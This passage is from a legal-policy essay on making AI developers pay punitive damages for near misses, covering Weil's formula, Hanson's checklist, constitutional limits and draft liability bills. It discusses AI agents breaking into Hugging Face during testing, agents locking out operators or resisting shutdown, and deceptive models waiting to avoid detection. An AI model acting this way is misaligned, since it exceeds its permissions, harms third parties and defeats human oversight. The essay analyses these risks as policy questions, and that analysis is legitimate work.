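The post is ambiguous about CT, and the award depends heavily on which meaning a court uses. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but when he explains how a jury would find it, he says it depends only on how much compensable harm the system has actually done. He also uses actual harm in the clinical trial, where each participant gets a hundredth of $2 billion regardless of how likely the trial was to go wrong. If the court counts the $50 million the flood actually cost, CP and CT are equal and the factory's award drops from $500 million to $5 million. The developer would then pay, on average, about one percent of the cost of the risk. Only the expected-harm version achieves Weil's aim of making companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

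Under that version, the factory would still receive $500 million if the flood had done $5 million of damage and every other possible near miss had also been a tenth as costly. The award would be hard to defend under the constitutional limits on punitive damages, because it depends on the disaster that did not happen and hardly at all on the factory's loss. It would also be an enormous windfall for the factory, and Weil suggests that legislation could divert part of the money into an AI safety fund.

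### Putting a number on a disaster that did not happen

A jury can work out what a flood cost from invoices. It has nothing comparable for N, and any error in N passes straight through to the award. With the other figures in the flood case unchanged, the results are these:

| Estimated chance of the $10 trillion disaster | Expected loss (N) | Punitive award to the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $50 million |
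| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $5 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $50 billion |

Experts could easily disagree by this much. When Weil explained the idea on the AXRP podcast, he used a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people as an example, which matches the last row.

Weil proposes to get N from model evaluations, which test what a model can do and what it tends to do. Evaluators would choose a route to disaster, such as the attack on utilities, and estimate the chance that the model could carry it out and the chance that it would if it could. If both chances are one in a thousand, the combined chance is one in a million. They would repeat this for other routes and add up the expected losses. Weil treats the total as a lower bound, because the evaluators will not think of every route. He would also have them look for more general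 signs of danger, such as a tendency to deceive people or to resist being shut down.

Tests can measure how often a model deceives its users in a laboratory, but they provide much less evidence of how often that deception would lead to a national blackout. Nobody has a record of such blackouts to check an estimate against, so evaluators would have to guess the second rate and multiply it by the first.

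Juries would also have to avoid judging with hindsight. The formula uses the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the company trained or released the model, given what the company knew or should have known. Weil writes that evaluators may use the accident to choose which routes to study but should not raise their probabilities because of it. Elsewhere he presents the accident as an advantage, because by the time of the trial the way the system failed provides new information about its dangers. In the AXRP interview, he tried to reconcile these positions by saying that the failure can reveal what the developer should have known, but that a jury should not read too much into it.

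Jurors would have to apply this fine distinction after a flood had already happened. Professors Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi have argued that juries are poor at setting punitive damages because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, considers their evidence too weak to justify changing the law. In experiments, mock jurors gave erratic awards, which became larger and more variable after the jurors deliberated.

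Weil does not claim that juries would be accurate, but argues that any policy for reducing AI risk, including regulation, rests at least implicitly on an estimate of how large the risk is, and that regulators have to make theirs before anything has gone wrong. This is true up to a point, but a regulator can require developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet without deciding whether the risk is one in a million or one in 10 million. A jury has to decide, and its choice between those two estimates changes the damages by $450 million.

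He also thinks the errors would average out. He told AXRP that what matters is that developers expect to pay roughly in proportion to the risk, and that noisy juries can produce that expectation as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. But a company with limited assets can't pay the largest awards in full, so the more awards vary, the less it pays on average for the largest risks. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can raise only $15 billion would pay $8 billion on average.

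### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged the breach in a report the following month. Weil published his formula before the breach, so applying it here is an inference from his criteria, not his own judgment.

The breach looks like a near miss. The agents went beyond what their testers intended and damaged Hugging Face, which could presumably have sued for the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. OpenAI could easily pay such a claim, so a court could also collect punitive damages for a larger risk. Because the harm came from a test, the court would have to ask what running that test, with the safeguards then in place, might have led to. It would be wrong to charge OpenAI for every danger the model might pose after release, since releasing it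 would be a separate decision.

OpenAI would probably answer that the agents were pursuing a narrow goal and were never going to cause a catastrophe. Weil told AXRP that developers who could show they had been really confident that a system had narrow or short-term goals might not have risked anything very bad, but he doubted that they could usually show it. That confidence is harder to claim after an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test.

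The elasticity would depend on which precaution the court had in mind. Cutting the test environment off from the internet would have prevented this breach and made similar tests safer, but it would do nothing about an agent that a customer runs on a water system. Making the agents less willing to break into computers without permission would reduce the danger in both places. Isolating the test environment is the cheaper fix but covers fewer situations, so OpenAI's lawyers would want the jury to focus on that, while Hugging Face's would want it to focus on the agents' behavior.

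A jury that agreed on all of this would still have to estimate N. With the invented figures from the flood case, Hugging Face might collect $50 million or $5 billion, depending on which expert the jury believed, and either amount would have little to do with its own losses. Hugging Face might also prefer to settle. That would not defeat the purpose of the scheme, because a company that feared a $5 billion award would pay more to avoid a trial, but it would leave later courts without a precedent.

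### Hiding the small accidents

A developer could respond to Weil's scheme by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large danger. After the flood, for example, it could stop its customers from connecting the model to water pumps. The floods would end, but the model would be just as likely to override its operators when it ran something else. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this kind of failure.

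The formula partly solves this problem. If the developer makes near misses half as likely without reducing N, CT falls by half and the punitive damages in each remaining case double. Expected punitive damages therefore stay at $10 million, and the developer saves only on compensation. Weil concedes that a developer could still avoid punitive damages if it could eliminate compensable harm altogether.

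It would not have to go that far. As near misses become rarer, each award grows until it exceeds what the company can pay. If the expected loss is $10 million and the company can pay $15 billion, that happens once the chance of a near miss drops below about one in 1,500. Beyond that point, any further suppression reduces the expected bill. The defense also works only if CT means expected harm. If juries use the harm actually done, halving the number of near misses halves the bill. To use expected harm, a jury has to estimate how likely the flood was before it happened, which brings back the problem of hindsight.

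A developer would spend less by concealing a risk than by preventing it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. That argument is especially strong here, because an internal evaluation that put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 would be the plaintiff's best evidence. Weil's standard somewhat reduces the incentive not to investigate, since it also counts what the developer should have known. But a plaintiff would find it much harder to prove what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

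### Disasters that come without warning

The scheme fails for a disaster with no smaller accidents before it. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that if some uninsurable risks are unlikely to produce such warning shots, neither punitive nor compensatory damages can reduce them.

Some of the most worrying systems may never cause a near miss. A model capable enough to deceive its operators and patient enough to wait for a good opportunity would not give itself away over a drug trial. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Weil on this, imagining very capable systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that even such systems might make failed attempts, or might not care about getting caught once they had what they wanted. He added that the scheme does not need many near misses, or in principle any. If developers expect that a dangerous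 system would probably cause a smaller accident first, they will work to avoid the punitive award. A developer usually can't tell in advance whether its system would be clumsy or patient, so fear of a clumsy failure could make it more careful about both.

The largest harm that punitive damages can cover depends on how many near misses occur for each uninsurable catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms of up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can insure. He told AXRP that insurance policies now tend to top out at around $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion. With ten near misses, it would be only $100 billion, and Weil considers ten too few to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. The flood example assumed 10,000 near misses per disaster, which kept the awards to sums a large company could pay.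 No one knows the real ratio. The Hugging Face breach shows that near misses happen, but not how many to expect before a catastrophe.

Human extinction is too large a harm for any ceiling of this kind. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them has an expected cost of $80 billion. Even if a near miss were certain to come first, the award would be eight times the largest insurance policy. If the chance of a near miss were 1 percent, the award would be $8 trillion. The company would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so it would have no more incentive to avoid a risk of extinction than to avoid a much smaller risk that would also bankrupt it.

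Weil doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect disasters without warning. If near misses proved unlikely, though, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs. He also wants compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer might be more cautious than a developer that doesn't believe in the danger. He was still presenting both ideas alongside strict liability in a February 2026 talk listed by Harvard College (2026).

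### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to charge for near misses without asking anyone to estimate the risk. His post *Foom Liability* is about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, and he wants a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. Because the scenario requires many things to go wrong in a particular order, he expects many near misses for every disaster, and he would charge more for the closer ones.

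His formula is D = (M + H) × F^N. D is the total damages and H is the harm the victims suffered. M is a fixed sum greater than zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. The legislature or court would choose both. N here is a count, unlike Weil's N. It is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
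4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owners monitored it negligently.
6. Its values changed greatly.
7. It fought its owners for control of itself.
8. It stole property that did not belong to its owners.

If M is $10 million, F is 3, and the court finds that the pumping agent acted as an agent and fought for control, the damages for the flood are $60 million times nine, or $540 million. That is close to Weil's figure, but only because F is 3. If the court also finds that the agent could do a wide range of tasks, the total triples to $1.62 billion. The theft condition would cause the same problem in the Hugging Face case, since a court would have to decide whether breaking into a company's systems amounts to stealing its property.

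Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that it would limit it less than it seems to. Many of its conditions are matters of degree, and he finds it hard to justify weighting them all equally. He would rather estimate the right quantity, even badly. Filan suggested a compromise in which experts would spend a year designing a simple checklist to approximate Weil's formula. Weil liked the idea and said that a legislature could enact such a checklist, but he doubted that anyone yet knew enough to design it.

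One advantage of Hanson's version is that a company cannot reduce its damages by persuading a jury that catastrophe was ten times less likely than the plaintiff's expert claimed, because the jury never considers the question. But a company also cannot reduce them by showing that the risk really was tiny. Supporters of the proposal have very different views of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe, said that he could see it helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply also titled *Foom Liability* first describes it as a near-total ban on building the most advanced systems, and later calls it a modest improvement on a pause.

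### Trout's objections

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, agrees with Weil about the problem but not the remedy. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises four objections to using punitive damages this way. One is that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, which is the problem of missing near misses. Another is that courts' estimates of the correlation would be ad hoc and highly variable, and would leave out much of what experts and developers know. Weil's plan for evaluations is meant to address this objection, but under his formula a jury must estimate the elasticities as well as N, and he gives no method for measuring the elasticities.

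Trout also doubts that the awards would make developers more careful. A punitive award for a flood is a very indirect way to get a company to reduce the risk of a national blackout, and he thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The figures in the flood case support him. If the developer's expert persuades the jury that the chance of disaster was one in 10 million instead of one in a million, the company saves $450 million, so it would be worth spending tens of millions on the expert and lawyers. Research that made the disaster ten times less likely would save the same amount only if the jury noticed the difference.

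Trout would instead charge developers in advance, through a government fee on every large training run based on experts' estimates of the risk. Since the fee is due whether or not anything goes wrong, it would work even for disasters that come without warning. But setting it requires much the same estimate of risk that Trout does not trust courts to make, before there is any accident to learn from. In an AXRP interview, Weil raises a general objection to taxing AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, he says, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A fee based mainly on computing power could charge a careful developer as much as a careless one.

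The fourth objection is legal. Trout calls the scheme an unprecedented use of punitive damages that might violate constitutional due process, and says it would require a major change to all of tort law. Weil concedes that courts are unlikely to make that change. He told AXRP that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious than he is. He still wants plaintiffs to make the argument, because it would be worth a lot if even one state accepted it.

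## Would courts be allowed to award such damages?

Suppose the flood did $20 million of damage to the food factory instead of $50 million, and every other possible near miss would also have cost two-fifths as much as before. Weil's formula would still give the factory $500 million in punitive damages, 25 times its compensation. Suppose also that the state treats frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, so the factory did not have to prove that the developer was careless.

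The developer would almost certainly win an appeal. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which the factory has not proved. Even if it had, the award would probably be too large under the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

### Proof of malice or recklessness

Most states follow something close to section 908 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which reserves punitive damages for conduct that is outrageous because it shows an evil motive or reckless indifference to the rights of others. Its commentary excludes ordinary carelessness, such as mistakes and errors of judgment. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is stricter. A plaintiff there must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, and must tie it to the company's officers, directors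 or managing agents.

A plaintiff who sues under strict liability can still get punitive damages by also proving the worse conduct they require. Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, and in 1974 investigators found plutonium in her apartment. After her death, her father sued. The judge told the jury that the company was strictly liable for plutonium that escaped from its plant, but that punitive damages required much more serious fault. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal safety regulation of nuclear plants did not bar such an award. The Court did not consider the amount, and the parties later settled for $1.38 million.

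To prove recklessness, the factory would have to show that the developer knew of the danger and failed to take a precaution whose burden was small compared with the risk. A test report about agents that lock out their operators, followed by a release with no fix, might be enough. The developer's public warnings about AI catastrophe would help the factory less, because they show that the developer knew of a general danger but not that it passed up an easy way to reduce this one.

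Juries sometimes award punitive damages against the makers of automated systems. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. That was a little under five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, because compensation alone can leave even a company that meant no harm with too little reason to be careful. In his AXRP interview, he acknowledged another view, that punitive damages express society's disapproval. People who hold that view have good reason to object to punishing a company that nobody has shown to be careless.

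Judges can extend strict liability to frontier AI alone because they already apply it to one dangerous activity at a time. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts have no similar way to make an AI-only exception to the malice requirement for punitive damages. A court that dropped the requirement in an AI case would also have to drop it for car crashes and falls on wet supermarket floors.

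### The limits on size

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court has long interpreted it to rule out "grossly excessive" punitive damages, but it first struck down an award for its size in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, had paid about $40,750 for a new BMW and found out nine months later that the company had repainted it before the sale. The jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages, about $4,000 for each of the roughly thousand repainted cars that BMW had sold as new across the country. Alabama's supreme court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, still 500 times his loss.

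The justices voted five to four that the award was excessive. They told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with the civil or criminal penalties for similar misconduct. They based these guideposts on fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know beforehand what conduct a state punishes and how severely.

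The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal car accident in Utah, and his insurer, State Farm, refused to settle the claims against him for the amount his policy covered. He and his wife sued the company for bad faith, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that few punitive awards well above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy due process, and that where compensation is substantial, the limit might be one to one. Utah's supreme court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

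One part of Kennedy's opinion is especially bad for Weil's argument because it rejects the reasoning behind the example of the untraced solvent spills. Utah's judges had defended the $145 million award partly by arguing that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. Kennedy replied that this figure had no bearing on whether the award was proportionate to the Campbells' harm.

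The AI developer would do well on all three of the Court's guideposts. Nobody has proved that it did anything reprehensible. The punitive damages would be 25 times the compensation, and because $20 million in compensation is substantial, a court might allow no more than another $20 million in punitive damages. Even at nine to one, the factory would get only $180 million. The comparable penalties are also small, since California's 2025 law on frontier models sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The awards in Weil's clinical trial example, at 200 to 1, would be even harder to defend.

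### High ratios that survived

The Supreme Court has never set a fixed maximum ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The majority in *Gore* wrote that a higher ratio may be acceptable when a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss, when the injury is hard to detect, or when its value is hard to measure.

*Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003) is the best-known case of this kind. Bedbugs bit two guests at a Motel 6 in Chicago after the motel had refused an exterminator's offer to spray every room for $500. Managers told desk clerks to call the insects ticks, and the clerks kept renting out rooms they had marked as unfit. A jury awarded each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of about 37 to 1. Judge Posner upheld the awards a few months after *State Farm*. Like Polinsky and Shavell, he reasoned that damages should be higher when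 wrongdoers often escape liability. He added that without large awards, few people would sue a rich company over bedbug bites.

The factory could rely on Posner's first argument, but the facts of his case would not help it much. The motel knew about the bedbugs and lied about them, and each guest's loss was too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A company with $20 million in damage can afford to sue without a punitive award. The participants in Weil's clinical trial would have a case closer to the Mathiases', particularly if the developer had known that its system deceived people.

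### Disasters that never happened

Weil writes that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on risks that never came about. The nearest is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, used a bogus claim to land to try to cheat Alliance out of royalties. Alliance spent $19,000 defending its title, and a West Virginia jury added $10 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award. Justice John Paul Stevens compared it with what Alliance might have lost if the scheme had worked, possibly $5 million to $8.3 million. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, but the majority in *Gore* later adopted the reasoning.

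The factory could rely partly on *TXO*. If the engineers had taken two more days to regain control, the water might have destroyed the whole plant, worth perhaps $120 million. The punitive award is only about four times that potential loss. But the developer would answer that TXO had been trying to cause the larger loss. The factory would also have to show that losing the plant was likely, not just possible.

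Punitive damages would be harder to justify for the national blackout, because nearly all its victims would be outside the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) concerned Jesse Williams, an Oregon smoker whose widow won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyer had asked the jury to think about how many other people in Oregon had died like Williams. The Court held, five to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. It also explained that the potential harm it had allowed to count in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff.

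Weil's formula conflicts with this ruling. Because N covers everyone a disaster might hurt, almost all of the $500 million reflects harm to people outside the case.

His supporters could try to distinguish the two situations. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, objected that a company cannot defend itself against the claims of absent victims. Philip Morris could not show, for example, that a particular smoker had known the danger. The AI developer could defend itself fully, since the dispute is about how dangerous its own model was, and it could call experts on that. Philip Morris had also warned that other smokers might sue too, making it pay for the same deaths more than once. The AI developer would not face that problem, because a disaster that didn't happen has no victims to sue.

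Breyer's other main objection would be harder to answer. He worried that jurors would have to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they were hurt. Those smokers were at least real people whose deaths somebody could have counted. For the blackout, jurors would have to guess both how many victims there would have been and how likely it was that there would be any.

The factory could still tell the jury about the blackout. Breyer accepted that conduct that risks harm to many people is likely to be more reprehensible, and that a jury may consider this. Stevens, who dissented, could not see the difference between increasing an award for that reason and punishing the company for the harm. But the distinction would matter in the factory's trial, where the judge could let an expert say that the same fault might have cut off water and power to millions of people. If the expert then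 calculated N and multiplied it, the judge would have to step in at the developer's request, because the jury would be punishing the developer for harm to strangers.

The widow eventually kept her award. Oregon's supreme court upheld it again on a point of state procedure, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's last appeal in March 2009, according to SCOTUSblog's *Philip Morris USA, Inc. v. Williams*. A ratio of almost 100 to 1 survived, but the U.S. Supreme Court never decided whether it was excessive. Philip Morris had also knowingly deceived its customers for decades, which is much worse than anything the factory has proved.

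State borders also limit punitive damages. In *Gore* the justices held that Alabama could protect its own consumers but could not use punitive damages to set policy for the whole country. BMW had sold only 14 of the repainted cars in Alabama. If only 3 percent of the people the blackout would have hurt live in the factory's state, and the court counts only them, the $500 million falls to $15 million. An award that small would pass any test of proportion but would have little effect on the developer.

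### State caps

Many states limit punitive damages by statute, and these limits can be tighter than the constitutional ones. The table applies the general rules in five states to the factory's $20 million, assuming it is all economic loss. Most of these rules have exceptions.

| State | General limit on punitive damages | Most the factory could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $350,000 | $350,000 |
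| Colorado | The amount of compensation, or up to three times that in some cases | $20 million to $60 million |
| Ohio | Twice the compensation | $40 million |
| Texas | Twice the economic loss, plus up to $750,000 for other losses | $40 million |
| New Jersey | Five times the compensation, or $350,000 if that is more | $100 million |

California and New York have no general cap on punitive damages, so the factory's lawyers would ask the court to apply the law of one of those states. The court might agree if the developer trained and released the model there, but it could just as easily choose the law of the state where the flood happened.

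Any legislature that adopted Weil's scheme would have to exempt it from the state's own cap, but Weil told AXRP that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue.

### Punitive damages as payment for harm to society

Catherine Sharkey, Abraham's coauthor on *Untangling AI Liability*, has a theory that might avoid some of these limits. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, her 2003 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that courts already use punitive damages to make companies pay for harm to people beyond the plaintiff, and proposes that they do so openly. The extra money would count as compensation for society, and much of it would go into funds for the other victims. On this theory, Gore could have recovered for the other Alabama buyers of repainted cars, as long as the money went to them.

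Sharkey (2024) argues in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)* that courts' focus on proportion has led them to overlook another purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter companies by making them bear the cost of widespread harm.

Sharkey's theory is useful to Weil because *Philip Morris* forbids *punishing* a company for harm to strangers, and a state could say that its awards were meant to deter or compensate instead. But relabeling the awards would not remove the guesswork that troubled Breyer, and judges would probably suspect that they were still punishment. The theory also works best when there are victims to pay. The three untraced solvent spills in the earlier example had victims, but the blackout was a near miss that hurt no one. Sharkey's point about deterrence could extend to such a case, but her point about compensation could not.

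### What a legislature could do

Weil argues that state courts have the power to drop the malice requirement and let juries count unrealized risks, but the Supreme Court would then have to accept that developers had adequate notice. He thinks a statute might provide that notice, because a company could read it before releasing a model. A legislature could also limit the change to AI.

Notice would help with only some of the objections. A developer with notice could still argue that a ratio of 25 to 1 was excessive and that the jury had punished it for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Developers would also need to be able to tell from the statute roughly how much they might owe, which is difficult when the amount depends on a jury's estimate of N. Hanson's checklist would give better notice, since a developer could work out most of the amount in advance. A federal statute would also avoid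 the problem of state borders, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Gore* that Congress can make policy for the whole country.

The simplest alternative is to multiply compensation by a fixed number. English legislators did this in about 65 statutes between 1275 and 1753, and American antitrust plaintiffs still collect three times their losses. Courts would have little trouble awarding such damages, but the factory would receive $60 million in all, most of it unrelated to the size of the possible disaster.

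A statutory penalty could be much larger in relation to the plaintiff's loss. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railroad had overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each, and each won a $75 penalty under an Arkansas statute, more than 110 times the overcharge. The Supreme Court upheld the penalties, reasoning that a legislature may fit a penalty to the public wrong instead of the private injury. That reasoning is much closer to what Weil needs than anything in the punitive damages cases. The Constitution still limits such penalties, however. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a federal appeals court ordered a judge to consider whether $925 million in fixed statutory damages for automated phone calls was unconstitutionally severe.

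The penalties for oil spills show how this could work without proof of fault. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal government can charge a company for every barrel it spills, and the maximum is several times higher if the company was grossly negligent. BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion in such penalties after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico. By law, 80 percent of that money went into a trust fund for restoring the Gulf coast.

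A legislature could write a similar schedule for AI, with a fixed penalty when an agent locks out its operators and a larger one when it also copies itself to other computers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill includes civil penalties. But Congress based the oil penalties on barrels actually spilled, which an engineer can estimate. An AI schedule would have to set a penalty for each kind of near miss based on the disaster it might have become, so legislators would face the same uncertainty as juries under Weil's proposal. They would face it only once, though, and developers would know the penalties. Victims would lose their reason to sue unless the statute gave them a share, and penalties would depend on a public official choosing to bring a case.

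### Paying into a safety fund

Weil would keep the private lawsuit and have legislators divert part of the punitive award into an AI safety fund. Some states already take a share of punitive awards. Georgia takes 75 percent in product liability cases, and Oregon's law gave the state a share of the Philip Morris award. Ohio's supreme court split an award without a statute in *Dardinger v. Anthem* (2002), when it cut punitive damages against a health insurer to $30 million and sent much of the money to a cancer research fund.

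A fund would deal with the complaint that the factory gets a windfall, but it would not change the ratio between the award and the factory's loss, or the fact that the award reflects harm to strangers. It might also let the developer argue that the award is an excessive fine. The Supreme Court has held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines doesn't apply to punitive damages in a private lawsuit when the government receives no share. Once a state takes part of the money, the award looks more like a fine, as Stevens pointed out in his *Philip Morris* dissent. He thought this made it easier to justify counting harm to the public, but it also strengthened his view that the ban should apply.

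The fund would also encourage the two sides to settle. If the state took 75 percent of a $500 million award, the factory would keep $125 million before paying its lawyers. A $250 million settlement before the verdict would give the factory twice as much and cost the developer half as much, while the fund would get nothing. Legislators could take a share of settlements too, but the parties could then describe most of the payment as compensation for the flood.

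## What would the strict liability bills do?

Judges may never create strict liability for frontier AI, and the punitive damages Weil proposes would almost certainly need a statute. Legislators and campaigners have drafted several liability bills since 2025, but none has become law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, goes furthest. The institute published it in July 2026 as a template for state bills.

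### When the ARCH Act would apply

A frontier developer would be strictly liable once the harm from its model passed any one of four thresholds:

- at least 100 people die;
- at least 500 people suffer substantial physical injury or illness;
- critical infrastructure suffers a significant disruption;
- property damage exceeds $1 billion.

The thirty deaths in the water case are too few for the first threshold, but the disaster would still qualify because thousands of people fell ill and 600,000 had no water for eleven days, which a court would surely call a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The families would not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

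Deaths and injuries from separate events can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, and so can property damage. If a company's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, the act could cover them, even though no single death would be considered a catastrophe. But each family would have to show that the company's models had caused at least 99 other deaths.

Under the thresholds, if a model kills 99 people and does no other harm, their families have to sue in negligence or products liability. One more death would let all the families sue under strict liability, so developers would have a strong reason to dispute individual deaths.

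Some of the drafting would cause trouble in court. The act lets victims sue over harm "from a violation" of its strict liability section, but that section only assigns liability and doesn't prohibit anything, so it is unclear what would count as a violation. The act also doesn't list the losses that victims can recover, so the restaurant owner who lost eleven days of business would have to persuade a judge that his loss counts as part of the catastrophe.

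### Who would pay, and for how long

The act covers companies that have a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. The 10^26 figure is in brackets, so each legislature can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can handle at least two kinds of intellectual task and can cause harm on the scale of the four thresholds. That capacity for harm would be easy to prove after a disaster.

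*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary, describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The act is broader, because its computing threshold applies to the company rather than to each model. A developer that has done one training run of that size would also be liable for its smaller models if they were dangerous enough. But a company that has never done such a run would be outside the act, even if it cheaply built an equally dangerous model by training it on the outputs of a larger one.

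The act makes frontier developers who worked on the same model jointly and severally liable. Suppose one company trained a model, a second gave it extra abilities, and the model then caused $4 billion of damage. If a court assigned three-quarters of the responsibility to the first company, the victims could still collect the whole $4 billion from the second, which could then claim $3 billion from the first. If the first company was bankrupt, the second would lose that $3 billion. Developers would therefore have a reason to check the finances of the companies whose models they build on.

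A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model, or any model derived from it, caused within five years. This clause is meant to extend liability but could also narrow it, because the act's general rule has no time limit after release and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. A developer could argue that the more specific clause replaces the general one for published weights, which would give it narrower liability than a competitor that kept its model on its own servers. Nobody can recall published weights, and people may still be using them after five years.

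The act would exempt deployers, software firms that build on the model, resellers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, unless they are affiliated with the developer. The water utility and the software firm would owe nothing under the act, though the victims could still sue them for negligence. Even if the utility had carelessly switched off a rule that required an engineer's approval, the developer would owe the victims the full amount, and could recover some of it from the utility only if the state's general rules allowed that.

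The act overrides terms of service that require arbitration or limit liability, and it voids any contract term that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend one. Liability insurance policies require insurers to do both, so this second provision may go further than its drafters meant. A judge would probably conclude that it was not aimed at insurers, because the act's findings describe contracts with business customers as the problem. A legislator who used the template should still add an exception for insurers.

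The act would also cover deliberate misuse. The institute's summary gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, and the text has no exception for harm involving a criminal. The victims would still have to prove that the model "caused" the deaths, which would be hard if the killers had other help.

### What Weil's scheme would still lack

The state attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the disaster disrupted critical infrastructure. Oddly, the penalty might be capped for a developer whose model helped kill 10,000 people with a virus, but unlimited for one whose model shut down a power grid and killed nobody. A large penalty could also leave less for the victims, since it would come out of the same limited assets as their compensation.

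The act does not create punitive damages or require insurance. Because it leaves other remedies in place, victims who could prove malice or recklessness might still get punitive damages under the state's ordinary rules, but the act would not make them easier to get. It also does not solve the problem of harm that exceeds a company's assets.

The thresholds cause a bigger problem for Weil, who wants courts to make developers pay damages after near misses. The clinical trial in his example did $10 million of damage to 100 people, far too little for the act to apply. The breach of Hugging Face would not qualify either. The flood at the food factory might qualify if a court thought that locking a small town's engineers out of a pumping station for a day significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. But the developer would have a good argument that it didn't. Victims of most near misses would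 still have to rely on existing law.

The act would do the most good for disasters between those extremes. If a model caused $5 billion in damage, a developer that can raise $15 billion could pay in full, and strict liability would make it pay without a long dispute over its testing. To match Weil's scheme, the act would also need strict liability for much smaller accidents, with punitive damages that don't require malice.

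### New York's test of human conduct

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A8833), introduced by Assemblyman Alex Bores in June 2025, would cover those smaller accidents. It would make the company that first trained a model strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using it, if the training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The bill sets no minimum amount of harm and excludes only defamation claims.

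Under A8833, the victim would have to show that the model did something that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. This resembles an employer's liability for employees. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the employer pays, however carefully it hired and trained the driver. The developer would pay for its model's "carelessness" in the same way. Ramakrishnan's negligence proposal also compares the model's conduct with a person's, but unlike A8833, it would let the developer argue that it had been careful.

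Many torts and crimes depend on what someone intended, and it is hard to say what a model intends. Under the bill, if a person who acted as the model did would have had the required state of mind, the jury presumes that the model had it too, unless the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer cannot do this simply by arguing that machines have no minds.

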